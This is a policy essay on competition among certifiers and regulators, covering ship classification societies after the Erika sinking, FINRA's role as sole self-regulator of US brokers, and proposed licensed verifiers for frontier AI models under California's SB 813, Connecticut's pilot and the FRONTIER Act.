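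RINA's first report was severe and the ship did go to a yard, so this is not a clear case of an owner escaping repairs. But the owners did gain a new judge of whether the repairs were good enough. The French commission noted that surveys since 1997 had found the ship sometimes in poor condition and sometimes acceptable.

RINA surveyed the *Erika* again about three weeks before it sank, and asked for further measurements of the steel's thickness within two months (The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions*). The official inquiry found corrosion beyond the societies' own limits (MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion*, 2000). The oil company Total-Fina had chartered the ship even though it had its own inspection service.

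RINA said that the Erika's sister ships had also suffered structural problems, three of them serious, and that it had no access to this history (MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom*). It urged societies to exchange all their records when a ship moves from one society to another. RINA had an obvious interest in blaming missing information, but lawmakers adopted its proposal.

The societies already had an agreement that required a ship's new society to take over the old one's recommendations and report back on them, so a missing transfer rule doesn't explain the disaster. In the first three months of 2000, after internal checks, RINA withdrew class from 22 ships (MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000)), which suggests that its surveys had been too lenient.

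### Rules for changing society

The European Commission's *The Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (March 2000) proposed closer monitoring of classification societies and a duty to pass on a ship's complete history file. The loss of another old tanker, the Prestige, off Spain in 2002 kept up the pressure for stricter laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) now governs the societies that EU countries may use.

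Under the regulation, the old society must give the new one the ship's whole file, including overdue surveys and repairs. The new society cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed the overdue work as the old society specified. If a ship is changing class for safety reasons, the flag state must also have a chance to ask for a full inspection. Societies must report every transfer, suspension and withdrawal within 72 hours to the database that European port inspectors use.

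IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) adds a stricter rule for older ships. If a ship is under 15 years old, the new society can check that the owner has done the overdue work. If the ship is 15 or older, the old society must check it, so the owner cannot choose a more lenient society to do so. Conditions of class that are not yet overdue move with the ship and keep their deadlines.

An owner can still change societies before a deadline passes and let the new society decide whether a repair is adequate. The Erika might have avoided the stricter rule this way. Bureau Veritas would have had to carry out the thorough survey if RINA had notified it of the transfer after the survey was overdue, but with earlier notice RINA could have done the survey itself, as it did in 1998.

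Entry surveys make it expensive for old ships to change societies. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* requires a full survey in dry dock for any joining ship aged 20 years or more. Charterers can raise the cost further. After the Erika sank, oil companies operating in France agreed to accept ships over 14 years old only if the same society had classed them for at least two years (MarineLink), so an owner who moved such a ship would lose those customers for a while, however lenient the new society was.

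The European Commission must also assess each society at least every two years and may inspect ships at random. It can fine a society up to 5 per cent of its average yearly turnover from its recognised work, and must withdraw recognition if repeated, serious failures make the society an unacceptable threat to safety. Removing a large society would be disruptive, but others could take over its ships. CMS had no realistic replacement for the Joint Commission.

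The regulation also bars a society from depending substantially on one company for its revenue, which makes it easier for the society to refuse a client.

### A public score for each society

Port inspectors provide a check that owners don't pay for and societies don't control. Under an agreement called the Paris MoU, European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious defects until the owner fixes them. Inspectors record whether the society was responsible for a defect, for example because it had certified something that was plainly unsafe. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors held a society responsible in about 100 of the detentions.

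The Paris MoU then rates each society on three years of results. It uses a benchmark of 2 per cent of inspections, allows a margin for chance, and gives the top rating to societies clearly below the benchmark. The table shows nine of the 31 named societies that had enough inspections for a rating from 2023 to 2025.

| Society | Inspections | Detentions blamed on it | Rate | Limit for top level | Level |
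|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | 335 | High |
| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% | 219 | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | 209 | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | 156 | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | 118 | High |
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | 107 | High |
| Phoenix Register | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | 7 | Medium |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% | 5 | Medium |
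| Bulgarian Register | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 1 | Low |

The ratings separate the large societies from the weakest small ones. Across the whole list, inspectors blamed the society in 0.24 per cent of inspections for societies rated high and 1.8 per cent for those rated medium. Part of the gap may come from the ships, since small societies may attract older and worse-run vessels. Inspectors also choose ships partly by risk, so they see more of a weak society's worst ships than they would in a random sample.

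The ratings barely distinguish among the large societies. DNV could have had almost 13 times as many detentions and kept its top rating. RINA has the same rating, although in 2025 inspectors found 46 serious defects for which it was responsible, against 10 for DNV, which had issued more than twice as many certificates. The Paris MoU reports that defects blamed on societies have risen without changing any society's rating, and it plans a new rating method for July 2027. Until then, a charterer would learn more from the underlying figures than from the ratings.

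Chance also affects the ratings of small societies. Intermaritime Certification Services reached the top level with no detentions in 78 inspections. A society with a true detention rate of 2 per cent, about five times the average, would have a one-in-five chance of no detentions in that many inspections.

Inspectors use the ratings when deciding how risky a ship is. The latest ratings have applied since 1 July 2026, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. Riskier ships face more inspections, so the clients of a poorly rated society spend more time in port. This gives owners a reason to care about a society's strictness even if nobody hiring their ships checks the ratings.

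The record does not cover ships that never call at these ports. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without stopping, and of fraudulent certificates and false flags.

### Whether ships still hop

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. Ships in relatively bad condition and ships that had changed before were more likely to change flag and society. This is consistent with owners escaping scrutiny, but old ships in poor condition also change hands, and a new owner may prefer a different society for unrelated reasons. The data also predate the 2009 regulation, so they cannot show whether its transfer rules worked.

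People in the shipping trade still suspect some owners of switching classification societies in the hope of more lenient treatment. TradeWinds reported on a small ship, the Transatlantic, whose case people described as this kind of "class jumping". One case doesn't show how common the practice is.

Cariou and Wolff started from the premise that inspectors target ships partly by flag and society, so an owner may change either to avoid inspections. An owner who switches societies for this reason needs one with a good rating, whereas an owner with the older motive, escaping a repair, needs a lenient one. A well-rated society has some reason to turn away a bad ship because a detention would count against it, but the generous limits make one more detention nearly harmless to a large society.

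Some evidence suggests that knowing a ship's society is useful to inspectors. *On ship Detentions* (2023) analysed monthly data for 2010 to 2021 from the Paris MoU and its Asian counterpart, the Tokyo MoU, and found that society and flag were among the main factors explaining detentions. This doesn't show that lenient societies make ships worse, because owners of bad ships may seek out particular societies. For an insurer setting premiums, the correlation matters more than its cause.

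No study seems to have measured whether owners leave a society when its rating falls, or whether societies become stricter in response. The share of inspections ending in detention rose from 2.99 per cent in 2019 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the Paris MoU could not trace the rise to any particular kind of defect. The increase is weak evidence about the certifiers, because most detentions are not the society's fault.

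### The competition case against IACS

Competitors must cooperate to have a common minimum standard, and they can also use that cooperation to keep others out. The European Commission opened an investigation of IACS in January 2008 because it was concerned that IACS might have prevented other societies from joining, taking part in its technical work, and getting the background documents they needed to apply its standards (European Commission's *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009); Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS pledges on ship classification*).

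The EU was pressing classification societies both to cooperate and to compete. Its regulation of April 2009 required recognised societies to consult each other and harmonise their rules. In May the Commission sent preliminary findings under competition law to IACS, the main forum for this work.

The case ended in October 2009 without a fine or a finding that IACS had broken the law. In IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, the association promised to:

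- admit any society that meets published criteria, and let an independent board hear appeals;
- use outside auditors to check members' quality systems;
- let non-members join its technical working groups;
- publish its technical resolutions and background documents, for any society to use free of charge.

The Commission made these promises legally binding. IACS kept some control over newcomers, since a new member normally has no vote until its own staff have contributed to the technical work for three years. This rule is a reasonable guard against societies that want membership without doing the work, but it also favours large firms that can spare engineers.

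Neelie Kroes, the EU's competition commissioner, said the decision "opens up the ship classification market". The decision did little to reduce the dominance of IACS members, which still held more than 90 per cent of tonnage in 2024. The settlement made it easier for small societies to adopt good rules, but it could not give them the worldwide network of surveyors that owners want.

Joint rules also limit competition between societies on standards. Since April 2006 IACS has had common rules for the hulls of new double-hulled oil tankers and bulk carriers, so a builder cannot get thinner steel approved by switching societies. Members can still set stricter requirements. Around 2001 Lloyd's Register, DNV's predecessor and the American Bureau of Shipping announced a tougher regime than IACS required, and others feared a "super-IACS" (Lloyd's List 2009).

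The common minimum limits how far classification societies can compete by loosening their written rules, while the transfer rules and port inspections limit competition through lax surveys. Under the transfer rules, the old society sends the ship's file to the new one, and it has no reason to hide the faults of a client that is leaving. This is an advantage over the EU's rules for medical devices, which require the manufacturer to disclose earlier refusals.

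The public record is harder to copy because it depends on thousands of ships regularly visiting ports whose governments have their own inspectors. The Paris MoU does not rate a society with fewer than 60 inspections in three years, and even with 60, one detention is enough to keep it out of the top level.

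## FINRA, the single self-regulator of US brokers

Nearly every US firm that trades shares or bonds for the public must belong to FINRA, which can expel a firm from the business. These firms cannot switch to a competing body, whereas a shipowner can move to another classification society as long as any outstanding repair requirements carry over.

### A law written for several associations

American stock exchanges policed their own members for more than a century with little federal oversight. In 1934, after the 1929 crash, Congress created the SEC and made the exchanges register with it. This requirement did not cover dealers who traded directly with each other instead of on an exchange. Those dealers formed voluntary bodies in 1933 and 1936, but the industry's leaders and the SEC came to agree that an association needed legal status to regulate the trade effectively, according to the SEC's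 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004).

Congress created that status in the Maloney Act of 1938. It could have enlarged the SEC, but thought it "distinctly preferable" to let associations of brokers do most of the work under the SEC's supervision (D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024)). William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the industry to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door" (quoted in an article on using FINRA as a model for AI regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank).

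The act allowed more than one association. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939, and nobody set up a rival. The only other association registered in 2004 was the National Futures Association, which mainly oversees futures trading. A second association for brokers would still be legal today, but it would need enough members to pay for its own inspectors, and the SEC would have to approve its rules, so it could offer firms little that FINRA does not.

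At first, brokers did not have to join an association. An SEC study in 1963 found that nobody was examining those who stayed out. The SEC suggested making them join, but Congress told it to inspect them itself, to the same standard as NASD. The SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)* describes the resulting programme, SECO ("SEC Only"). Brokers could choose between a private regulator and a public one for almost twenty years.

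A former SEC examiner recalled that SECO inspections tended to be comprehensive, so the program does not seem to have been lenient. But the inspections took up staff time the SEC needed elsewhere. When many brokerage firms began to fail around 1969, the SEC's New York office had ten examiners to cover 2,000 member firms and review 1,700 SECO reports. Some offices had an unofficial rule to concentrate on SECO firms and on inspections prompted by a specific concern, which left little time to check how well NASD was doing its job.

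The SEC asked to end SECO, the public alternative, which closed at the end of 1983 because of its cost. There is no evidence that brokers had used it to escape discipline. In the same year Congress made membership of a self-regulatory body compulsory for virtually all brokers, although the SEC can grant exemptions.

### Two rulebooks for the same firms

NASD had no rival association, but it shared members with the exchanges, and a large firm often belonged to both NASD and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Each body had its own rules on matters such as capital and sales practices and sent its own inspectors. The SEC could name one body to check a firm's finances, and the bodies could agree to divide other duties, but conflicting rules and repeated inspections remained.

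The SEC's 2004 review covered both this duplication and competition between markets. By then electronic markets had taken more than half of the trading in Nasdaq shares. An exchange that depends on trading for revenue may not want to discipline the firms that bring in that trading. At the small National Stock Exchange, a single member paid about 47 per cent of all transaction charges in 2003.

Nasdaq complained that some markets could attract traders through lax regulation, but its competitors replied that they regulated trading effectively. Nasdaq was losing business to them, so its complaint is weak evidence. The SEC was still asking the public whether markets were using "lax regulation" to win customers. The review established that markets had a motive to be lenient but did not measure how lenient they were.

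The SEC then set out several ways to reorganise the system. The table shows four of them.

| Option | Who would regulate brokers' conduct | Could a broker switch? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing bodies, with more independent boards | NASD, NYSE and other exchanges | Partly, by choosing which exchanges to join | Conflicting rules and repeated inspections would continue |
| Hybrid | One body, while exchanges policed their own trading | No | The body would still depend on its members for money and expertise |
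| Competing hybrid | Several bodies, with each broker choosing one | Yes, from time to time | Brokers could switch to avoid discipline |
| Direct regulation | The SEC | No | Congress had long considered it too expensive |

The two hybrid designs relied on separating rules about members from rules about markets. Capital requirements are clearly rules about members, and rules on the sequence in which an exchange fills orders are clearly about markets. A ban on front running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order, could belong to either category.

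The competing hybrid is the closest the SEC came to designing competition between self-regulators of brokers. The SEC hoped that competition would discipline the regulators, but foresaw that a firm could switch "whenever regulatory action loomed", and that a regulator might go easy on an important member that could leave. It therefore suggested limiting how often firms could switch and considered requiring every body to have the same rules for members. It did not discuss a rule like the one for ships, under which the old body finishes its open cases before the switch. Such a rule would have stopped firms from switching to escape an open case, but a large member could still have threatened to leave at the next opportunity.

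### The 2007 merger

In November 2006 NASD and the NYSE's parent company announced a plan to combine their regulation of member firms. The industry lobbied for the plan as a way to cut costs. Micah Green of SIFMA, the industry's trade association, said compliance costs had risen from $13 billion in 2002 to more than $25 billion in 2005 (Langton (2007), in *NASD firms embrace streamlined, more efficient regulation*). But brokers already had two regulators in 2002, so duplication alone cannot explain the rise. A more likely cause is the new laws passed after Enron's collapse, which a merger would not remove.

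The SEC (2007) received 80 comment letters on the plan and approved it that July. The new body took the name FINRA. A rule change published by the SEC (2007) gave firms that had belonged only to the NYSE 60 days to apply to FINRA and win approval. The new arrangement was close to the SEC's hybrid, because the NYSE remained responsible for trading on its own market. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, promised to consolidate "two different member rulebooks and two different enforcement systems". That could not happen at once because FINRA began with NASD's rules and a set of rules inherited from the NYSE.

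A broker that belonged to an exchange and had no customers could trade elsewhere for its own profit without joining FINRA. High-speed electronic trading firms grew large under this exemption. In 2022 the SEC proposed to limit it to orders that firms send elsewhere to comply with price-protection rules, or that complete the share part of a combined share-and-option trade (RegAlert's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2022)). The SEC's final rule (2023) narrowed the exemption, which brought more trading firms into FINRA. The SEC had also considered abolishing the exemption, and requiring the firms to report their government bond trades without joining FINRA.

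### How FINRA works now

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 individual brokers. It receives no federal money and is funded by its members' fees and fines. Its by-laws require the board to have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it, though members elect some of them. In July 2026, members were due to elect one governor for small firms and one for large firms. The board's chairman in 2026 was Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the broker Raymond James (FINRA (2026)).

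FINRA needs the SEC's approval to change most of its rules. Its board approves a proposal and files it with the SEC, which invites public comment and generally has up to 240 days to approve or reject it. Since 1975 the SEC has also been able to delete or rewrite any FINRA rule. One current proposal would simplify the rules on brokers' outside jobs. FINRA first consulted its members about it in 2025, the SEC received more than 2,000 comments, and in May 2026 the SEC opened further proceedings to decide whether to approve it. FINRA's members can wait more than a year for a fairly modest change, although Thomas lists faster rule-making as an advantage of a self-regulatory body.

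Before a disciplinary case reaches the SEC and the courts, a FINRA panel hears it, the firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, and FINRA's board may then review the result.

The SEC sometimes overrules FINRA. It cancelled $1.6 million in fines against Scottsdale Capital Advisors and three of its officers, along with a lifetime ban on the firm's founder, which the firm's lawyers called an "extremely rare" result (The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*). Rare reversals could mean that FINRA usually gets cases right or that the SEC defers to it too readily. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, takes the second view. He calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on the evidence FINRA chose to admit (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

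### What brokers and customers gain from one body

The strongest argument for FINRA's monopoly is that a broker facing discipline cannot switch, or threaten to switch, to a more lenient regulator. FINRA can lose a member only if the firm closes or stops dealing in securities.

A single rulebook saves firms from complying with two versions of the same requirement and removes disputes over which version applies. But several bodies can enforce the same rules. American electrical laboratories compete to test products against shared standards, and the SEC's competing hybrid model could also have had common rules. The merger's supporters argued both that rules should be uniform and that one body should enforce them, but the savings from uniform rules support only the first claim.

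Records are harder to pool when there are several regulators. FINRA lets anyone look up a broker's customer complaints online, and the record follows the broker from firm to firm. William McBride, a broker with five complaints since 2008, sued to have them removed. A federal court dismissed his case in August 2026 because no federal law allows such a suit (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *William John McBride, Jr. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2026)). Competing regulators could share a database, but they would need a rule forcing them to, as classification societies did.

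Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to study everyone who worked as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them, and those firms tended to have worse misconduct records.

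So misconduct persisted even though one body held the records and anyone could read them. Misconduct was more common in places with many elderly and less educated residents, which suggests that some firms profit from customers who don't check, much like the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model. FINRA left many known offenders in the business, but the study does not show that a monopoly regulator causes misconduct to persist, because there was no competing regulator to compare it with.

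There seems to be no good study of whether the 2007 merger increased or reduced misconduct. The financial crisis began almost immediately afterwards, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate.

### Leaving FINRA without leaving the business

Brokers can leave FINRA's jurisdiction by changing what they sell. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022) followed brokers who left and found that many, including some with serious misconduct on their records, stayed in finance as investment advisers or insurance agents. The SEC or the states oversee investment advisers, and the states license insurance agents.

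Customers may hardly notice whether they are dealing with a broker or an insurance agent. A retired person can buy a bond fund from a broker or an annuity from an insurance agent, and may buy both from the same person in different years. If FINRA expels someone who then sells annuities to the same customers, the expulsion protects them only by limiting which products that person can sell them.

This is a form of certificate shopping, although the regulators aren't rivals doing the same job. A monopoly regulator covers a legally defined activity, and people can move to a neighbouring activity with a more lenient regulator. The stricter the monopoly regulator, the more they gain by moving. A single regulator therefore doesn't solve the problem of shopping unless it also covers close substitutes, or the regulators share records and honour each other's bans.

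FINRA's reach has recently expanded, but only within the securities business. The 2023 rule extended it to trading firms. In June 2026 a federal appeals court confirmed that FINRA could discipline Eric Smith, who owned and ran a brokerage firm's parent company but had never registered with FINRA. Smith had directed the sale of bonds using documents that contained false or misleading statements, and four investors put in $130,000. The law covers people "associated with" a member firm, and Smith controlled one (InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026)). Neither change affects a former broker who now sells only insurance.

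### Fees, capture and a thinly staffed supervisor

A firm that thinks FINRA is slow or expensive can complain to it, lobby the SEC or leave the business. FINRA announced in 2024 that it would raise its fees in stages through 2029. The increases may reflect more complicated markets and the cost of surveillance rather than waste. But FINRA has no competitor whose prices could be compared with its own, so the SEC has much less evidence for judging whether the fees are reasonable.

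Members can also influence a regulator without leaving it. The SEC's 1963 study concluded that self-regulatory bodies naturally tend to protect their members and falter without "pointed stimuli" from the SEC. The clearest example came in the 1990s, when NASD both owned the Nasdaq market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. After investigating price collusion among those dealers, the SEC reported in 1996 that they had gained substantial influence over NASD's governance and disciplinary process.

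NASD had directed special inspections at small day-trading firms, which made heavy use of Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, and had been far less aggressive towards the dealers. NASD was the only association those firms could belong to. If there had been another, they could have left, although the dealers could also have left if NASD had been strict with them. NASD settled the case by moving its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary.

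One body is also easier for a supervisor to watch than several, provided the supervisor has enough staff. Between 1980 and 1984 the number of registered brokers grew by 64 per cent, while the SEC's staff for overseeing self-regulatory bodies fell by 9 per cent. A GAO report from 1986 also found that the SEC generally preferred negotiating with these bodies to using the sanctions Congress had authorised. Those figures are old, but FINRA, like the Joint Commission, is hard to remove because it has no replacement, and this problem is greater for FINRA than for any other body described so far.

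### Alpine's challenge

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has argued for years that FINRA is unconstitutional. In 2018, while it was losing money, Alpine replaced a $100 yearly account fee with one of $5,000 a month, a 600-fold increase. FINRA filed a complaint in 2019, and in March 2022 a panel found that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees, taken customers' securities and improperly withdrawn more than $600,000 to pay an affiliated company.

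The panel expelled Alpine, told it to stop charging the fees and ordered it to pay customers more than $2.3 million (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). Alpine appealed within FINRA, which suspended the expulsion. Alpine also sued in federal court. In April 2023 FINRA alleged that Alpine had broken the order on fees more than 35,000 times, collecting over $4 million. FINRA began a fast-track procedure that could expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision.

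In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies, and a firm expelled from FINRA is shut out of the whole industry, so a later victory at the SEC might come too late to save it. The court allowed the fast-track hearing itself to go ahead. The ruling was preliminary and left the larger constitutional questions to the trial judge.

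The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, although recent decisions limiting federal agencies had suggested that it might (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)). FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC must review a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

On 23 April 2026 the trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed Alpine's suit. She held that FINRA is a private body, so the president does not have to appoint its officers, and that the SEC controls it closely enough to satisfy the Constitution. Alpine also claimed a right to a jury trial, but Howell said it would have to raise that claim directly in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

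The original disciplinary case moved no faster. FINRA's internal council upheld Alpine's expulsion in March 2025 but suspended it pending SEC review (InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025)). Alpine applied for that review in April, and in December the SEC granted a third extension of time for written arguments (SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025)). By then more than six years had passed since FINRA's complaint. Alpine could not switch to another regulator, but its appeals had delayed its expulsion, and customers bore the risk in the meantime.

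Other challenges continue. The judges in Smith's case said that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial, but did not decide the point because he had not raised it before the SEC. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA's staff exercise federal power and so must be appointed as federal officers. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in another broker's court case.

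FINRA's best defence in these cases is that the SEC can overrule it on almost everything. Each additional review strengthens that defence but adds delay, and avoiding the delays of a government agency was a major reason for using a private body. The Cato Institute calls the long shift of power from the self-regulators to the SEC "federalization", but concedes that some of it was justified because self-regulation had left gaps.

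### FINRA's reforms of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 FINRA began FINRA Forward, a review of its rules and inspections. Much of it updates old requirements, for example by letting firms send documents electronically by default. Some changes ease the rules themselves. FINRA has raised its gift limit to $300 and, with the SEC's approval, replaced the requirement that frequent day traders keep at least $25,000 in their accounts with new standards for borrowing during the trading day.

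The changes to inspections matter more for judging a monopoly. FINRA (2026) has moved some lower-risk firms from an inspection every four years to one every six, a third fewer inspections, though it says it monitors those firms in between. It now tells firms roughly which quarter to expect a scheduled inspection. CMS listed accreditors' advance warnings of inspections to hospitals among the reasons for its 2026 rule, but knowing the quarter helps a dishonest firm less than knowing the day.

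FINRA is also settling more problems informally. Under one programme, it shows a firm suspicious patterns in its trading data and lets the firm correct them. FINRA counted 602 alerts resolved this way in 2025 under newly added categories. The informal process may well fix honest mistakes faster than a formal case would, but the public learns less about who made them.

If competing certifiers had made the same changes, critics would probably have called it a race to laxity. FINRA has no competitors, so there must be another explanation. It may have been inspecting low-risk firms too often. Its members may also have persuaded it to make the changes, since it consulted them heavily on the reforms. The effect of fewer inspections would be easier to assess if FINRA published what later inspections found at firms on the longer cycle and at similar firms on the shorter one.

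FINRA's enforcement may change next. Outside reviewers have recommended that it give firms more information about the cases against them and clearer credit for cooperating, and it appears open to this (Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*).

### Proposals for competing self-regulators

The Cato Institute's article argues against putting so many functions in one private body. It proposes letting several specialised bodies compete to write standards, test and audit, while a government agency keeps the power to impose penalties or exclude a firm. The agency could compare the bodies' results, and rivals could check each other's work. Leaving penalties and exclusions to the agency would take the most coercive decisions out of private hands, which would weaken the constitutional objections Alpine has raised.

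It brings back the possibility of shopping, as the article acknowledges, and the article proposes a common federal minimum in response. The evidence from hospitals and credit ratings suggests that a written minimum is not enough, because certifiers can apply the same standard more or less strictly. The agency would need to check the bodies' findings itself, and the SEC found during the SECO years how quickly that kind of work can take up its inspectors' time.

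Competition among brokers' regulators would probably also need tighter rules on switching than the SEC sketched in 2004. A firm under investigation would have to stay with its current regulator until the case closed, and any new regulator would have to receive the firm's full record. Large firms would pose a harder problem, because a few of them could supply much of a small regulator's income. The European Union bars classification societies from depending substantially on one company, but a self-regulatory body with only a few members could not meet that condition.

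## Frontier AI: licensed competing verifiers or one standards body

Plans for checking the most capable AI models divide much as plans for reforming brokers' regulation do. Two states and a bill in Congress rely on several private verifiers, which a government licenses and developers choose between. Google and others want a single body like FINRA. The White House has persuaded six companies to hire auditors they choose themselves. Almost all of these laws and plans date from 2026, so none has produced results yet.

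### How the idea of competing verifiers developed

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, sets out the idea behind most of the licensing schemes. Governments would license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must not give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The private regulator would decide how to test for that and what the developer had to change.

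*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI in AI Frontiers, opposes licensing competing private verifiers but gives the usual case for it. Lawmakers understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and detailed rules go out of date as the technology changes. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition is supposed to keep their methods current.

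Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, proposed a voluntary version in 2025 called "private governance". Developers that opted in would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over what users did with their models. The government could license any number of private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

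Competition will improve the tests only if somebody rewards verifiers for better ones. A developer choosing a verifier can see at once which is cheap, quick and easy to deal with, but nobody may know for years which one catches dangerous models. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to hold verifiers accountable for results, so it has to be able to measure those results. When the harm is common, as with fraud, measuring results is probably easier than writing detailed rules. Results are much harder to measure for a catastrophe that has never happened.

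*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government might reward the private regulators in such a market. In the model, AI companies and regulators gradually copy whatever behaviour is most profitable. One possible scheme is a bounty, which pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. If regulators test well, companies behave better, so regulators stop earning bounties and have no reason to keep investing in better tests. Companies can then become reckless again.

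One proposal is to pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A good regulator then keeps its income even when every company behaves well. But the government still has to find out what regulators missed, so the problem of measurement remains.

### The laws in California and Connecticut

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), so developers will probably be unable to hire a designated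 IVO for some time.

Descriptions of SB 813 often refer to earlier drafts. One draft would have created a new state commission. Another would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. AI Frontiers' essay, which predates the signing, reported that the bill had failed. The law as signed neither requires developers to hire an IVO nor gives immunity to those that do. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

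An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Like UL's equal fees for a pass and a fail, this rule protects the IVO's current fee, but the IVO could still lose its next contract over an unfavorable result.

SB 813 doesn't clearly settle who writes the standard. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, so two IVOs could apply very different tests, both with the state's designation. The agency must also run working groups that help identify standards, and these must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

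The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, but the law doesn't require backchecks. IVOs must report each year on their methods, funding and governance. They don't have to report how many systems they passed or refused, so the agency could miss a verifier that passes far more systems than its rivals, which is one of the easiest warning signs to check.

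Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes both laws). Illinois went further in July by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers.

Connecticut's law authorises a multi-year pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. The state sets safety goals, the IVOs write the technical criteria, and companies choose whether to take part. Companies that pass get a seal of approval and evidence they can use in private lawsuits, according to Fathom, which supported the law. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

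The pilot could be useful for comparing the judgments of five verifiers working to the same goals. But a company that expects to fail can stay away, so the pilot will reveal much more about how verifiers treat willing clients than about how they would treat a company that had to pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

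The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers by size. A "very large" developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, over the previous three years, has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of the government licensing the first one able to take on the work. Developers in the tier below (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending) would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own published safety framework, and the auditor would not need a licence.

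A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. An applicant would propose its own tests and would get a license only if the Under Secretary found every part of its plan adequate. A licensed IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

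This standard leaves much to judgement. One IVO might value a model's medical benefits highly and accept a risk that another would refuse, and neither would be obviously wrong. A developer could therefore gain much more from picking a sympathetic IVO than a manufacturer gains from shopping among electrical laboratories.

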